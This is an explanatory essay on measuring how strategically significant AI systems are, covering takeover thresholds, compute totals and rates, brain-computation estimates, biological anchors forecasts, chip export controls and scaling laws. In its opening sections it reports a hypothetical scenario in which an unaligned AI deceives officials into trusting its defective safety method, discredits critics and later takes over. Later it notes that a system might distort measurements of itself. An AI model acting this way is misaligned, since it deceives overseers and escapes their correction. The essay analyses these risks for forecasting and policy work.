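# Measuring the strategic significance of AI: compute, operations per second, and measures based on tasks and time

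## What makes an AI system strategically significant, and what must a measure of it show?

An AI system's strategic significance is how much it changes who can achieve what against opposition, including its power to cause irreversible harm. A translation program with a hundred million users may have very little, while a program that finds flaws in other people's software faster than the owners can fix them may have a great deal, even if one agency owns the only copy. Governments, AI companies and forecasters cannot observe strategic significance directly, so they measure other quantities as proxies for it. Many proxies are counts of computation, either the arithmetic used to build a system or the arithmetic a machine can do each second. Others are measures of which tasks a system completes, how much time and money it needs to reach a goal, or how fast research and the economy grow once people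 use it.

The definition should include opposition because others usually want the same thing, or want to keep you from getting it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes ability as the power to steer the future towards outcomes one prefers. Its example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could steer the board towards a win while Garry Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. But Deep Blue had power only over a chessboard, and a strategically significant system must also be strong in contests that people care about losing.

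### Two accounts of a decisive threshold

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In an online reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, hosted by KatjaGrace (2014) as *Superintelligence 7*, the commenter JoshuaFox restated the definition as advantages "sufficient for complete world domination".

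The group could not agree on whether anyone had ever met that high standard. JoshuaFox offered the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, when Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that the conquests owed much to disease and hostage-taking, and that large numbers of local rebels had joined the Spaniards. (Years later Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI, added that an AI seizing power would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a war between human factions.) JoshuaFox also suggested the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which he thought might have allowed the United States to dominate the world had it attacked Soviet cities at once. The commenter Lumifer doubted it, because the bombers would have had to get through and the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of most of its manufacturing in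 1941 and 1942. The group could not settle whether these advantages had been decisive, even with almost seventy years of hindsight on the more recent one, so nobody should expect to read a decisive advantage easily off a chart beforehand.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo mainly disputes the use of economic growth as a yardstick, but he also proposes a different threshold, the point of no return. He defines it as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he says it will probably be a drawn-out period rather than a single day. It might come when somebody deploys a powerful unaligned system (one whose goals diverge from those its makers intended), when that system finishes training, or years earlier, when weaker systems send events off course.

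That point can pass without anyone dominating the world. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an unaligned system only has to neutralise the people who might stop it, a group he considered tiny when he wrote. The system convinces officials that the safety method its makers used on it worked, and that critics who ask for more are paranoid. Presumably many high-status humans will already believe this, so the system need only support them. It can then take over later, without hurrying. Other scenarios involve no dominant AI. AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that governments cannot agree on anything difficult, or destructive tools might spread until somebody causes a catastrophe that leaves no winner. Kokotajlo calls these scenarios a brainstorm and gives no probabilities. They show that one threshold can be crossed without the other, but not how likely that is.

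A decisive advantage can also come before most of the ability to reduce the risk is lost. If JoshuaFox was right about 1945, the United States held such an advantage and did not use it. A state with a comparable lead in AI might also hold back and keep paying for safety research.

A decisive strategic advantage and the point of no return have to be measured differently, and neither can be dated from the properties of the AI system alone. A decisive strategic advantage is a relation between rivals, so measuring it requires comparing the leader with everyone else, though people disagree about how big the lead must be. The point of no return depends on what people can still do about the danger, including who would listen to a warning and whether anyone could still switch the system off.

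### Totals and rates of computation

AI models consist largely of numbers, which computers usually store in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total operations in a calculation are also measured in FLOP (a trillion FLOP, for example), while the rate is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. The two units look alike, and writers often confuse them.

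Deep Blue ran at 11.8 billion FLOP/s, according to Yudkowsky. If it thought about a move for three minutes, it would perform 11.8 billion × 180, or about 2.1 trillion, operations. A machine a tenth as fast, running the same program, would need half an hour to perform the same number of operations and arrive at the same move. The slower machine would play just as well in a game by post, but it would lose a game played against the clock.

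Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The developer does this once per model. Inference compute is what it takes to run the finished model on a task, and it grows with every question and every copy. Much the same hardware can serve both purposes, so a company that has just trained a model may already be able to run it on an enormous scale. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, an older and very bullish forecast, put the training clusters of 2027 at the equivalent of more than ten million A100s (a data-centre chip made by Nvidia), with larger fleets for inference. It estimated that these could run automated researchers equivalent to perhaps 100 million human ones. The estimate rests on rough assumptions, such as a human thinking at 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. Whatever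 the right figure is, a model's training compute does not show how many copies somebody will run, or for how long.

The amount of work in an operation depends on the precision of the numbers used, so a count of FLOP means little unless that precision is known. Chip designers have moved from very precise 64-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which take less work to process. *summary of situational awareness the decade ahead* lists this change among the one-time gains behind the recent growth in AI computing power.

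### From chips to power

A week before the argument about Cortés, a participant in the same reading group asked in the comments on *Superintelligence 6* (2014) how one would compare the intelligence of three computers. Is one machine twice as smart as another because it can extract twice as many square roots in the same time? Or is it smarter by some constant amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead, or predict the folding of a protein with a few more residues? These questions are hard to answer because a doubling on one scale may be a small fixed step on another. The participant also suggested tabulating how much computation evolution had performed in each million years. They guessed, without figures, that computation would fall as organisms became more complex, since their generations were longer and their populations smaller, while intelligence probably rose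 faster and faster. If so, the amount of computation evolution performed was a poor guide to the intelligence it produced.

Another commenter proposed measuring something like productivity instead of intelligence, by counting "desirable or economically useful products". A third, who signed himself Tom, objected that professional sport is among the most economically successful activities in the world but is hardly a measure of intellectual achievement. He also doubted that today's economics would mean much after the upheaval that superintelligence (machine intellect far beyond the human) would bring.

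Tom's objection applies to only half of the proposal, since a desirable product need not have a price. He was also defending intelligence as what to measure. Money is a poor measure of strategic significance for a simpler reason, which is that a system could talk one minister out of a safeguard, or disable one radar network, without selling anything.

The square roots, the weather forecasts and the useful products belong to different stages of one causal chain. Inputs such as chips and operations give a system capabilities, meaning tasks it can do, and those capabilities affect research, the economy and who holds power. However, inputs may not produce the capabilities, and the capabilities may not have these effects.

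An AI system's capabilities depend as much on its methods as on the amount of computing power it uses. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that chess programs had recently improved much faster than hardware, so the same number of operations produced better play. With the program held constant, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in search depth and, it seemed, in playing strength. The arrangement of the hardware matters too. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), from the same reading group, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one. One fast machine and ten slow ones can therefore differ in how quickly they finish a task, even with the same combined FLOP/s. According to the post, there is no obvious way to multiply the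 quality of thinking by a number, as there is with its speed.

An improvement in a capability can speed up research by much less than the improvement itself. *Superintelligence 6* describes a hypothetical case in which Google makes finding things on the internet 10 percent faster. If its staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that did most of the staff's work would create a feedback loop, because each improvement would noticeably speed up the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that the length of each cycle in such a loop is critical. If every cycle takes the same fixed time, progress cannot become infinite within a finite period, however quickly the improvements grow. A list of the tasks a system can do does not include the cycle time.

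AI may become strategically significant before it has much effect on the economy, or without affecting it at all. Kokotajlo notes that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace clerks, but it might be well worth the money as an adviser to a political faction. Superpowers in a cold war might also keep their best systems off the market. AI companies could likewise use their systems for AI research instead of selling them widely, and *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that progress might then accelerate before most of the world knew about it.

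Power also depends on who else has a similar system. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that a feedback loop running through software alone would by default concentrate power in one company or country, while a loop that also ran through chips and factories would spread it among many. So two systems with similar abilities could lead to very different distributions of power. One member of the reading group thought that great skill in just one critical area, such as warfare or financial trading, could be enough to make a system powerful if it could also outwit anyone who tried to stop it.

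### Five tests for a measure

A measure taken anywhere along this chain has to answer five questions:

1. Does it rank systems correctly, so that the one with the higher score really is the more significant?
2. Does it mark where the decisive threshold lies?
3. Does it give warning, early enough for somebody to act?
4. Can an outsider verify it?
5. Can people, or the system itself, game it?

A measure that answers one of these questions well may not answer the next. Yudkowsky gives the example of the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from bricks of uranium and graphite. Adding uranium raised *k*, roughly the number of new neutrons that each neutron produced, and above *k* = 1 the reaction would sustain its own growth. Counting the layers would have shown which of two such piles was closer to that point, and any visitor could have checked the count. But the count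 alone would not have shown that layer 57 would be the critical one. Fermi knew because he had calculated it, and neutron-absorbing rods were in place when the layer was added. When he had a rod drawn out, *k* reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow mainly because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge late. Without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy, and that nobody understands AI as Fermi understood uranium. This lack of understanding is a problem for measures that count operations, because without a theory a count can rank systems but not show where the threshold is.

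Conversely, a test of whether a system can do one specific dangerous thing might mark a threshold clearly but be useless for ranking two systems that both pass.

Measures that give earlier warning tend to be less accurate. A developer knows roughly how many operations it intends to use before the model exists, but each step in inferring power from operations adds error. Effects in the world are much closer to what matters, but they appear late, and even a perfectly accurate sign that the point of no return has passed comes too late to act on. How early a warning must come also depends on the threshold. If people lose the ability to respond three years before world domination, a measure that gives two years' notice of domination comes a year too late.

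How easily a measure can be verified depends partly on where the evidence is. An inspector can count chips and the buildings that house them. But any record of how fast research is moving inside a company is in the company's own files, and if AI research accelerates before the wider economy does, the change will show up first in those files.

People have a reason to game a measure once its result affects them. A developer who faces costly rules above a certain score has a reason to lower the score without making the system less capable, and one who is looking for investors has a reason to raise it without making the system more capable. The system may also have reasons of its own to distort the result. Yudkowsky remarks that a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas a heap of uranium bricks will not try to push out an absorbing rod. Kokotajlo imagines an AI getting around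 an obstacle in this way by vouching for its own defective safety method. A measure can therefore serve forecasters well for years while nobody has a stake in the result, and stop working soon after a government writes it into law.

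## What do operations per second leave out?

A machine's FLOP/s figure is easy to find because the manufacturer usually publishes it. Roboticists and forecasters have compared it with an estimate for the human brain to work out when machines might think as well as people do. Governments have used it to decide which computers and chips a company may sell abroad.

### How fast is a brain?

Brains have no rated speed in operations per second, so researchers have to estimate one. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points, to detect edges and movement. His programs needed about 100 instructions for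 each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions a second for the whole brain.

The figure had changed before. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he got 10¹² in the early 1970s by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the mid-1980s he got 10¹³ by scaling up from the retina by the number of neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, which multiplied the estimate by ten.

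Moravec checked his result against Deep Blue. He rated its chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer doing 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth. This is a weak check, because he had no separate evidence for that efficiency. Yudkowsky's figure for the same machine was 11.8 billion FLOP/s, about 250 times lower than Moravec's. The 3 trillion is the speed an ordinary computer would need to imitate chips that can only process chess moves. Moravec put Deep Blue's general-purpose power at only a billion instructions a second, so his estimate of its speed is 3,000 times higher for chess than for other tasks.

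Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, scaled up from other parts of the brain. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) includes one of his estimates, based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10⁴ per neuron, so the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵. Another estimate, based on work on how people locate sounds, was 10¹⁴. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. According to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip that did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, cost about $10,000 in 2020. At that rate, $1,000 bought a thousandth of what Kurzweil had expected, if one of his calculations counts as one FLOP.

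Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might do the tasks people do. He consulted more than thirty experts and relied most on a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and each receives an electrical spike perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses every second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can copy with a single addition, so the same range serves as an estimate in FLOP/s. Modeling learning, the timing of signals and whether the neuron fires may take more operations. Carlsmith finds totals up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, which allows a hundred operations per spike even at the highest spike count.

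Carlsmith has less confidence in scaling up from one part of the brain. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is enough to roughly match human speed at that task. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires knowing how much of the visual cortex is classifying pictures when a person looks at one, which he compares to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He tries a few percentages, which he says he made up, and gets estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

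Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for every irreversible step of computation, such as erasing a bit, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10²² such steps a second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He distinguishes an amount that is enough from the minimum, which could be lower. Other people's estimates vary far more than his. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found published figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸, partly because people disagree about how much biological detail a working copy of the brain must include.

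### A chip as fast as a brain

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator (a chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI) that went on sale in 2022, has a rated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. On Carlsmith's central figure, one card does as much arithmetic as one brain. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, could already do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s when he wrote. No machine began to think like a person when it passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a government that had chosen that rate as its warning threshold would now get a warning with every delivery of these chips to a data centre.

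Carlsmith's conclusion can still hold, since he assumed the right software and an adequate supply of everything else a computer needs, but it depends mostly on those assumptions.

Operations per second leave out memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so matching the brain's memory would take 1,250 of them. Too little memory can also waste operations. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step, because storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had. Extra memory can make a machine more capable without making it faster. According to Moravec, Apple's first Macintosh and the later Mac Classic both ran at half a million instructions a second, but the Classic had 32 times the memory and could hold far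 larger programs, which it ran intolerably slowly.

The comparison also depends on numerical precision. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough for a synapse, since the evidence he reviews suggests that a synapse's strength has only a handful of distinguishable levels. Halving the number of bits usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second, so the same H100 counts as about one brain at 16 bits and two at 8 bits.

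The printed rate is also a peak, which a chip reaches only if every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. A unit contributes nothing while it waits for data or multiplies by zero, and neural networks multiply by zero constantly because many of the numbers in them are zeros. Cerebras claims that ordinary hardware wastes 50 to 98 percent of its multiplications this way, though the company designs chips to skip them and so has an interest in a high figure. Even the low figure would halve the useful rate, and the high one would cut an H100's useful rate to a fiftieth of a brain's.

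The hardest assumption to check is that the right software exists. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, joined by about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had a map of them since 1986. Updating every connection a thousand times a second would take 7 million operations a second, which an ordinary computer could have done in 1990. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The obstacle was that researchers did not know what each neuron does with its input, and more FLOP/s would not have solved that problem.

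### Messages instead of sums

A computer also has to move information between the parts that do the arithmetic, and a rate in FLOP/s doesn't measure that. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring this movement in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The benchmark times how quickly a computer can search a huge random network of points by following the lines, called edges, that join them.

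Nobody can run the benchmark on a brain, but a brain is a network, and a spike crossing a synapse is much like a computer following an edge. AI Impacts therefore estimated the brain's TEPS by multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴. The American supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time with 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, just above the bottom of that range.

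Communication may limit large machines more than arithmetic does. As a computer grows, the number of connections needed for fast communication between its processors increases faster than the number of processors. AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals along nerve fibres, which suggests that it faces a similar constraint. John Gustafson of Intel Labs, whom AI Impacts quotes, complained that supercomputer vendors had made high-precision arithmetic so fast that its speed hardly predicted how a machine would perform across the full range of applications.

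The TEPS estimate starts from almost the same biological quantities as Carlsmith's: the number of synapses and how often they carry spikes. Carlsmith's simplest model counts one FLOP per spike, whereas eight supercomputers that AI Impacts looked at had about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or some 500 operations per edge. At that ratio, a supercomputer with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would manage about 1.9 × 10¹² TEPS, roughly a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain and a three-hundredth of the highest. A machine can therefore equal a brain in FLOP/s and fall far short of it in TEPS. Which measure matters more depends on the program, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether the supercomputers' ratio applies to brains.

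The analogy between spikes and edges is imperfect. A point in the benchmark's network has 32 connections on average, while a neuron has several thousand. A spike's exact timing might let it carry more information than a step along an edge, and the estimate ignores any communication inside a neuron. AI Impacts therefore gives the number with many caveats, though it argues that communication in the brain is much easier to estimate than computation, because nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations.

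Measuring the brain in TEPS also gave a price for matching it, between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. In *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, Grace (2015) guessed that the price would fall to $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. She wrote that AI should then be replacing well-paid people, if hardware were all that human-level AI required. Price matters more than speed for strategic significance, because a single machine that equals one person changes very little. Moravec had asked why anyone would use a $20 million computer to make one artificial human when millions of real humans were available cheaply.

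### From a brain to a date

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when a computer would run as fast as a brain. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked when somebody could afford to train a system of that size. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, which would take a machine running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a little over three years.

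The term "biological anchors" comes from Cotra's report, finished in 2020. An anchor is a guess, taken from biology, at how much training compute a transformative AI would need. Several of hers began with the computing power of the brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest added up the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history, nearly all of it in nematode worms, and came to about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. She then used trends in spending and chip prices to project how much training compute developers could afford each year, allowing for better methods that would achieve more with each operation. She expected transformative AI to arrive around the time developers could afford the compute it required. Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gave her main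 results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He wrote his objection as an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec, whose 1988 book forecast strong AI for about 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second by then, which was his estimate for the brain at the time. The hardware arrived earlier than he expected, but strong AI did not come with it. Moravec reported that by early 2004 Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintoshes into a machine that passed 10 trillion operations a second, for about six million dollars.

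According to Yudkowsky, the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec graphed only the first. The hardware requirement falls every year as knowledge grows, so it must eventually meet the rising supply, but nobody can say when because nobody can plot the requirement over time. The brain provides one data point, but it reflects evolution's way of building a mind, which is nothing like an engineer's. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they understand computation less well than energy.

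He also argues that the figure for the brain may be far too high. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, while a chip can do a billion operations one after another in that time. The brain compensates by running billions of neurons at once, but many slow processors cannot in general replace one fast one. There should therefore be tasks that take a brain a vast number of operations and a computer very few.

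In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's Moravec replies that when computing power grows exponentially, even a thousandfold error moves the date by only ten years. Another character argues that the brain at least gives a range: AI is unlikely while the best supercomputers do ten million operations a second, and it would be surprising not to have it once they do ten quintillion. Yudkowsky answers that such a wide range can contain the right answer by luck, and that estimating the wrong quantity precisely doesn't help.

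A better reply from defenders of Cotra's method is that her result is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Once developers can afford to build it by scaling up current methods, somebody will probably have done so by that route or a cheaper one. New ideas could then only bring the date forward. This argument assumes that scaling up current methods would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He mostly expected systems built like GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

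He has been wrong on that point so far. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that progress since 2020 has come largely from scaling, much as Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm has overturned her method. Yet he now thinks her central date was about twenty years too late. The main error was in her allowance for better methods, which she had based mostly on one paper about image recognition and described as the part she had thought about least. She and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected training compute, adjusted for better methods, to grow about 3.6 times a year. Later data put the growth at 10.7 times a year. Alexander describes the required increase as about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster.

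The same arithmetic shows that the brain estimate had little effect on the forecast date. If Carlsmith's figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by less than two years at Cotra's growth rate and by about one year at the observed rate. The date depended mainly on the growth rate, which can't be inferred from the brain. Yudkowsky's complaint that forecasters were measuring the part they could see was therefore fair, even though the paradigm shift he expected has not come. He was probably also right that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's median date, though for now the evidence for that also comes from forecasts.

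### Which machines are too dangerous to sell?

An export official has a more modest problem than a forecaster, because the official only needs to know which machines to block from export and not how much computation a mind requires.

In the 1990s, American officials worried that foreign governments would use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and break codes. They rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence for exports above a limit that depended on the destination. Engineers calculated the rating from a computer's design, without running any program. Ordinary microprocessors kept catching up with the limits, so the government kept raising them. Buyers could also link small machines into a large one. Virginia Tech, for example, built a supercomputer from a room full of desktop Macs, which officials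 could not have detected by rating a single Mac.

In 2006 the government replaced this measure with one that counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The new measure suited physical simulations, including those of nuclear explosions, but it suited AI chips poorly because they gained most of their speed in operations on shorter numbers, which it did not count.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the export controls, wrote new rules for AI chips. It scored each chip by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and later named this score "total processing performance". A chip that does 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 1,600, and so does one that does 200 trillion 8-bit operations. A company therefore cannot change the score much by quoting its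 chip's speed for operations with fewer bits. The rules set one limit on this score and another on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and they covered only chips that exceeded both.

Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It was as fast as the H100 at AI arithmetic but had slower links between chips, which put it under one of the two limits and so outside the rule. Slower links hinder training a large model on thousands of chips much more than running a program that fits on a few. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the limit on links, so a high arithmetic score was enough to bring a chip under the rule. It also began to divide the score by the chip's area, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many small, dense chips.

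Nvidia then did the opposite with the H20, which had only a small fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed but had fast links and could read its memory at least as quickly. It was therefore much better at running models than its score suggested. Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, and a chip can read 4 trillion bytes a second from memory. The chip has to read all the parameters to produce one token for one user, so it can produce at most 40 tokens a second. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip performs only 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be using less than 1 percent of its speed. Serving many users together uses more of it, because each reading of the parameters serves the whole batch, but for much of this work a buyer would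 gladly give up arithmetic speed for more memory bandwidth.

The American government also began to consider memory bandwidth. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would require a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link bandwidth, citing the risk that such chips would end up in a supercomputer. That summer it agreed to let sales resume. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster. When the Bureau moved chips of that class to case-by-case review for China in January 2026, it set limits on both memory bandwidth and processing performance.

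Whenever the rule left out an aspect of chip performance, Nvidia had a commercial reason to build a chip that was strong in it. Adding memory bandwidth to the rule closes one gap, but it does not cover utilisation or software, which depend on the buyer. A team that keeps its chips busy twice as much of the time gets the same result as one that buys twice as many, and inspecting the hardware would not show how busy the chips are kept.

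The best argument for a crude rate is that the official has to decide before the chip leaves the country, when even the buyer may not know what it will run. The official cannot yet measure utilisation or software, but the peak rate is on the data sheet and an engineer can test it. Carlsmith defends his choice of FLOP/s in a similar way. He argues that even with memory and everything else in place, a computer still has to perform the operations a task demands in the time allowed. A low rate can therefore rule a machine out for a job with a deadline, though a high rate is not enough to show that the machine can do the job. Ruling a machine out is also valid only for the methods known on the day of the sale, because a better program can let a slower chip that the buyer already owns do the same job.

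## How closely does training compute track what a model can do?

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer used to train a particular model. It reflects how many chips the developer used, for how long, and how busy it kept them. That makes it a better proxy for what the model can do than a chip's rated speed, which shows only how much a buyer could compute. However, an outsider may have to estimate training compute.

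### Counting the operations

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token costs two, just as it does when the finished model runs. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, this gives a simple estimate:

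training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta reports that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens, and the result by six, gives an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, so the estimate for V3 counts only those 37 billion. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

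When a company keeps a model's training compute secret, outsiders have to estimate it from the company's chips or spending. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch inferred this from comments suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch based its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 on the likely size of related models and labelled it speculative.

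Developers may not have an exact figure either, because companies do not necessarily track the compute behind each model, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. A company could also claim that it had wasted many of its operations or spread them over several models, and an inspector would struggle to prove otherwise.

### From prediction error to abilities

In pre-training, traditionally the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers call its average error the loss. The loss falls so smoothly as models grow that a developer can forecast it before training begins, and formulas for doing this are known as scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one of the best known in 2022. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, it gives

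loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81, which halves the part above 1.69.

According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, this regularity made compute a reasonable proxy for capability. Compute also suited this role because people can count operations, and because chips are detectable and come from few makers.

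But the loss is an average over every kind of text, so it doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, it finishes about 1 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. A developer can use a scaling law to forecast that the next model will predict text better, but not whether it will be able to break into a power company's network.

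In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use benchmark results and theoretical models to defend differences in loss as a measure of important capabilities. They argue that returns to raw compute shrink so much that even a company whose budget grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will end up with little advantage. This conclusion assumes that small differences in loss mean small differences in ability, which may not hold for tasks with many steps. It also assumes that developers will keep training models to predict a fixed kind of text, but they have already moved much of their effort elsewhere.

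### The same ability for fewer operations

A developer with better methods needs less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. Models made by one method lie roughly along a rising line, and a better method moves the line to the left. If the better method reaches a given capability with a quarter of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

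Forecasters like effective compute because it combines chips, spending and methods in one number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that it grew by a factor of between 100,000 and a million from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with better pre-training methods contributing a factor of 5 to 50. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth at about 10 times a year, which it calls conservative. That is close to the 10.7 that Alexander used to correct Cotra's forecast. The gain from methods is much harder to estimate than the compute, and the published figures for it differ widely.

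The most commonly quoted figure, 3 times a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI of language model pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists other figures close to it, including a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times a year, but part of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. Restricting the data to open models and dividing out hardware prices left about 3 times a year. That figure is for running models, though, and may differ from the one for training them.

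Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score *C* for each model, which they related to its training compute *F* by

C = k × ln F + b

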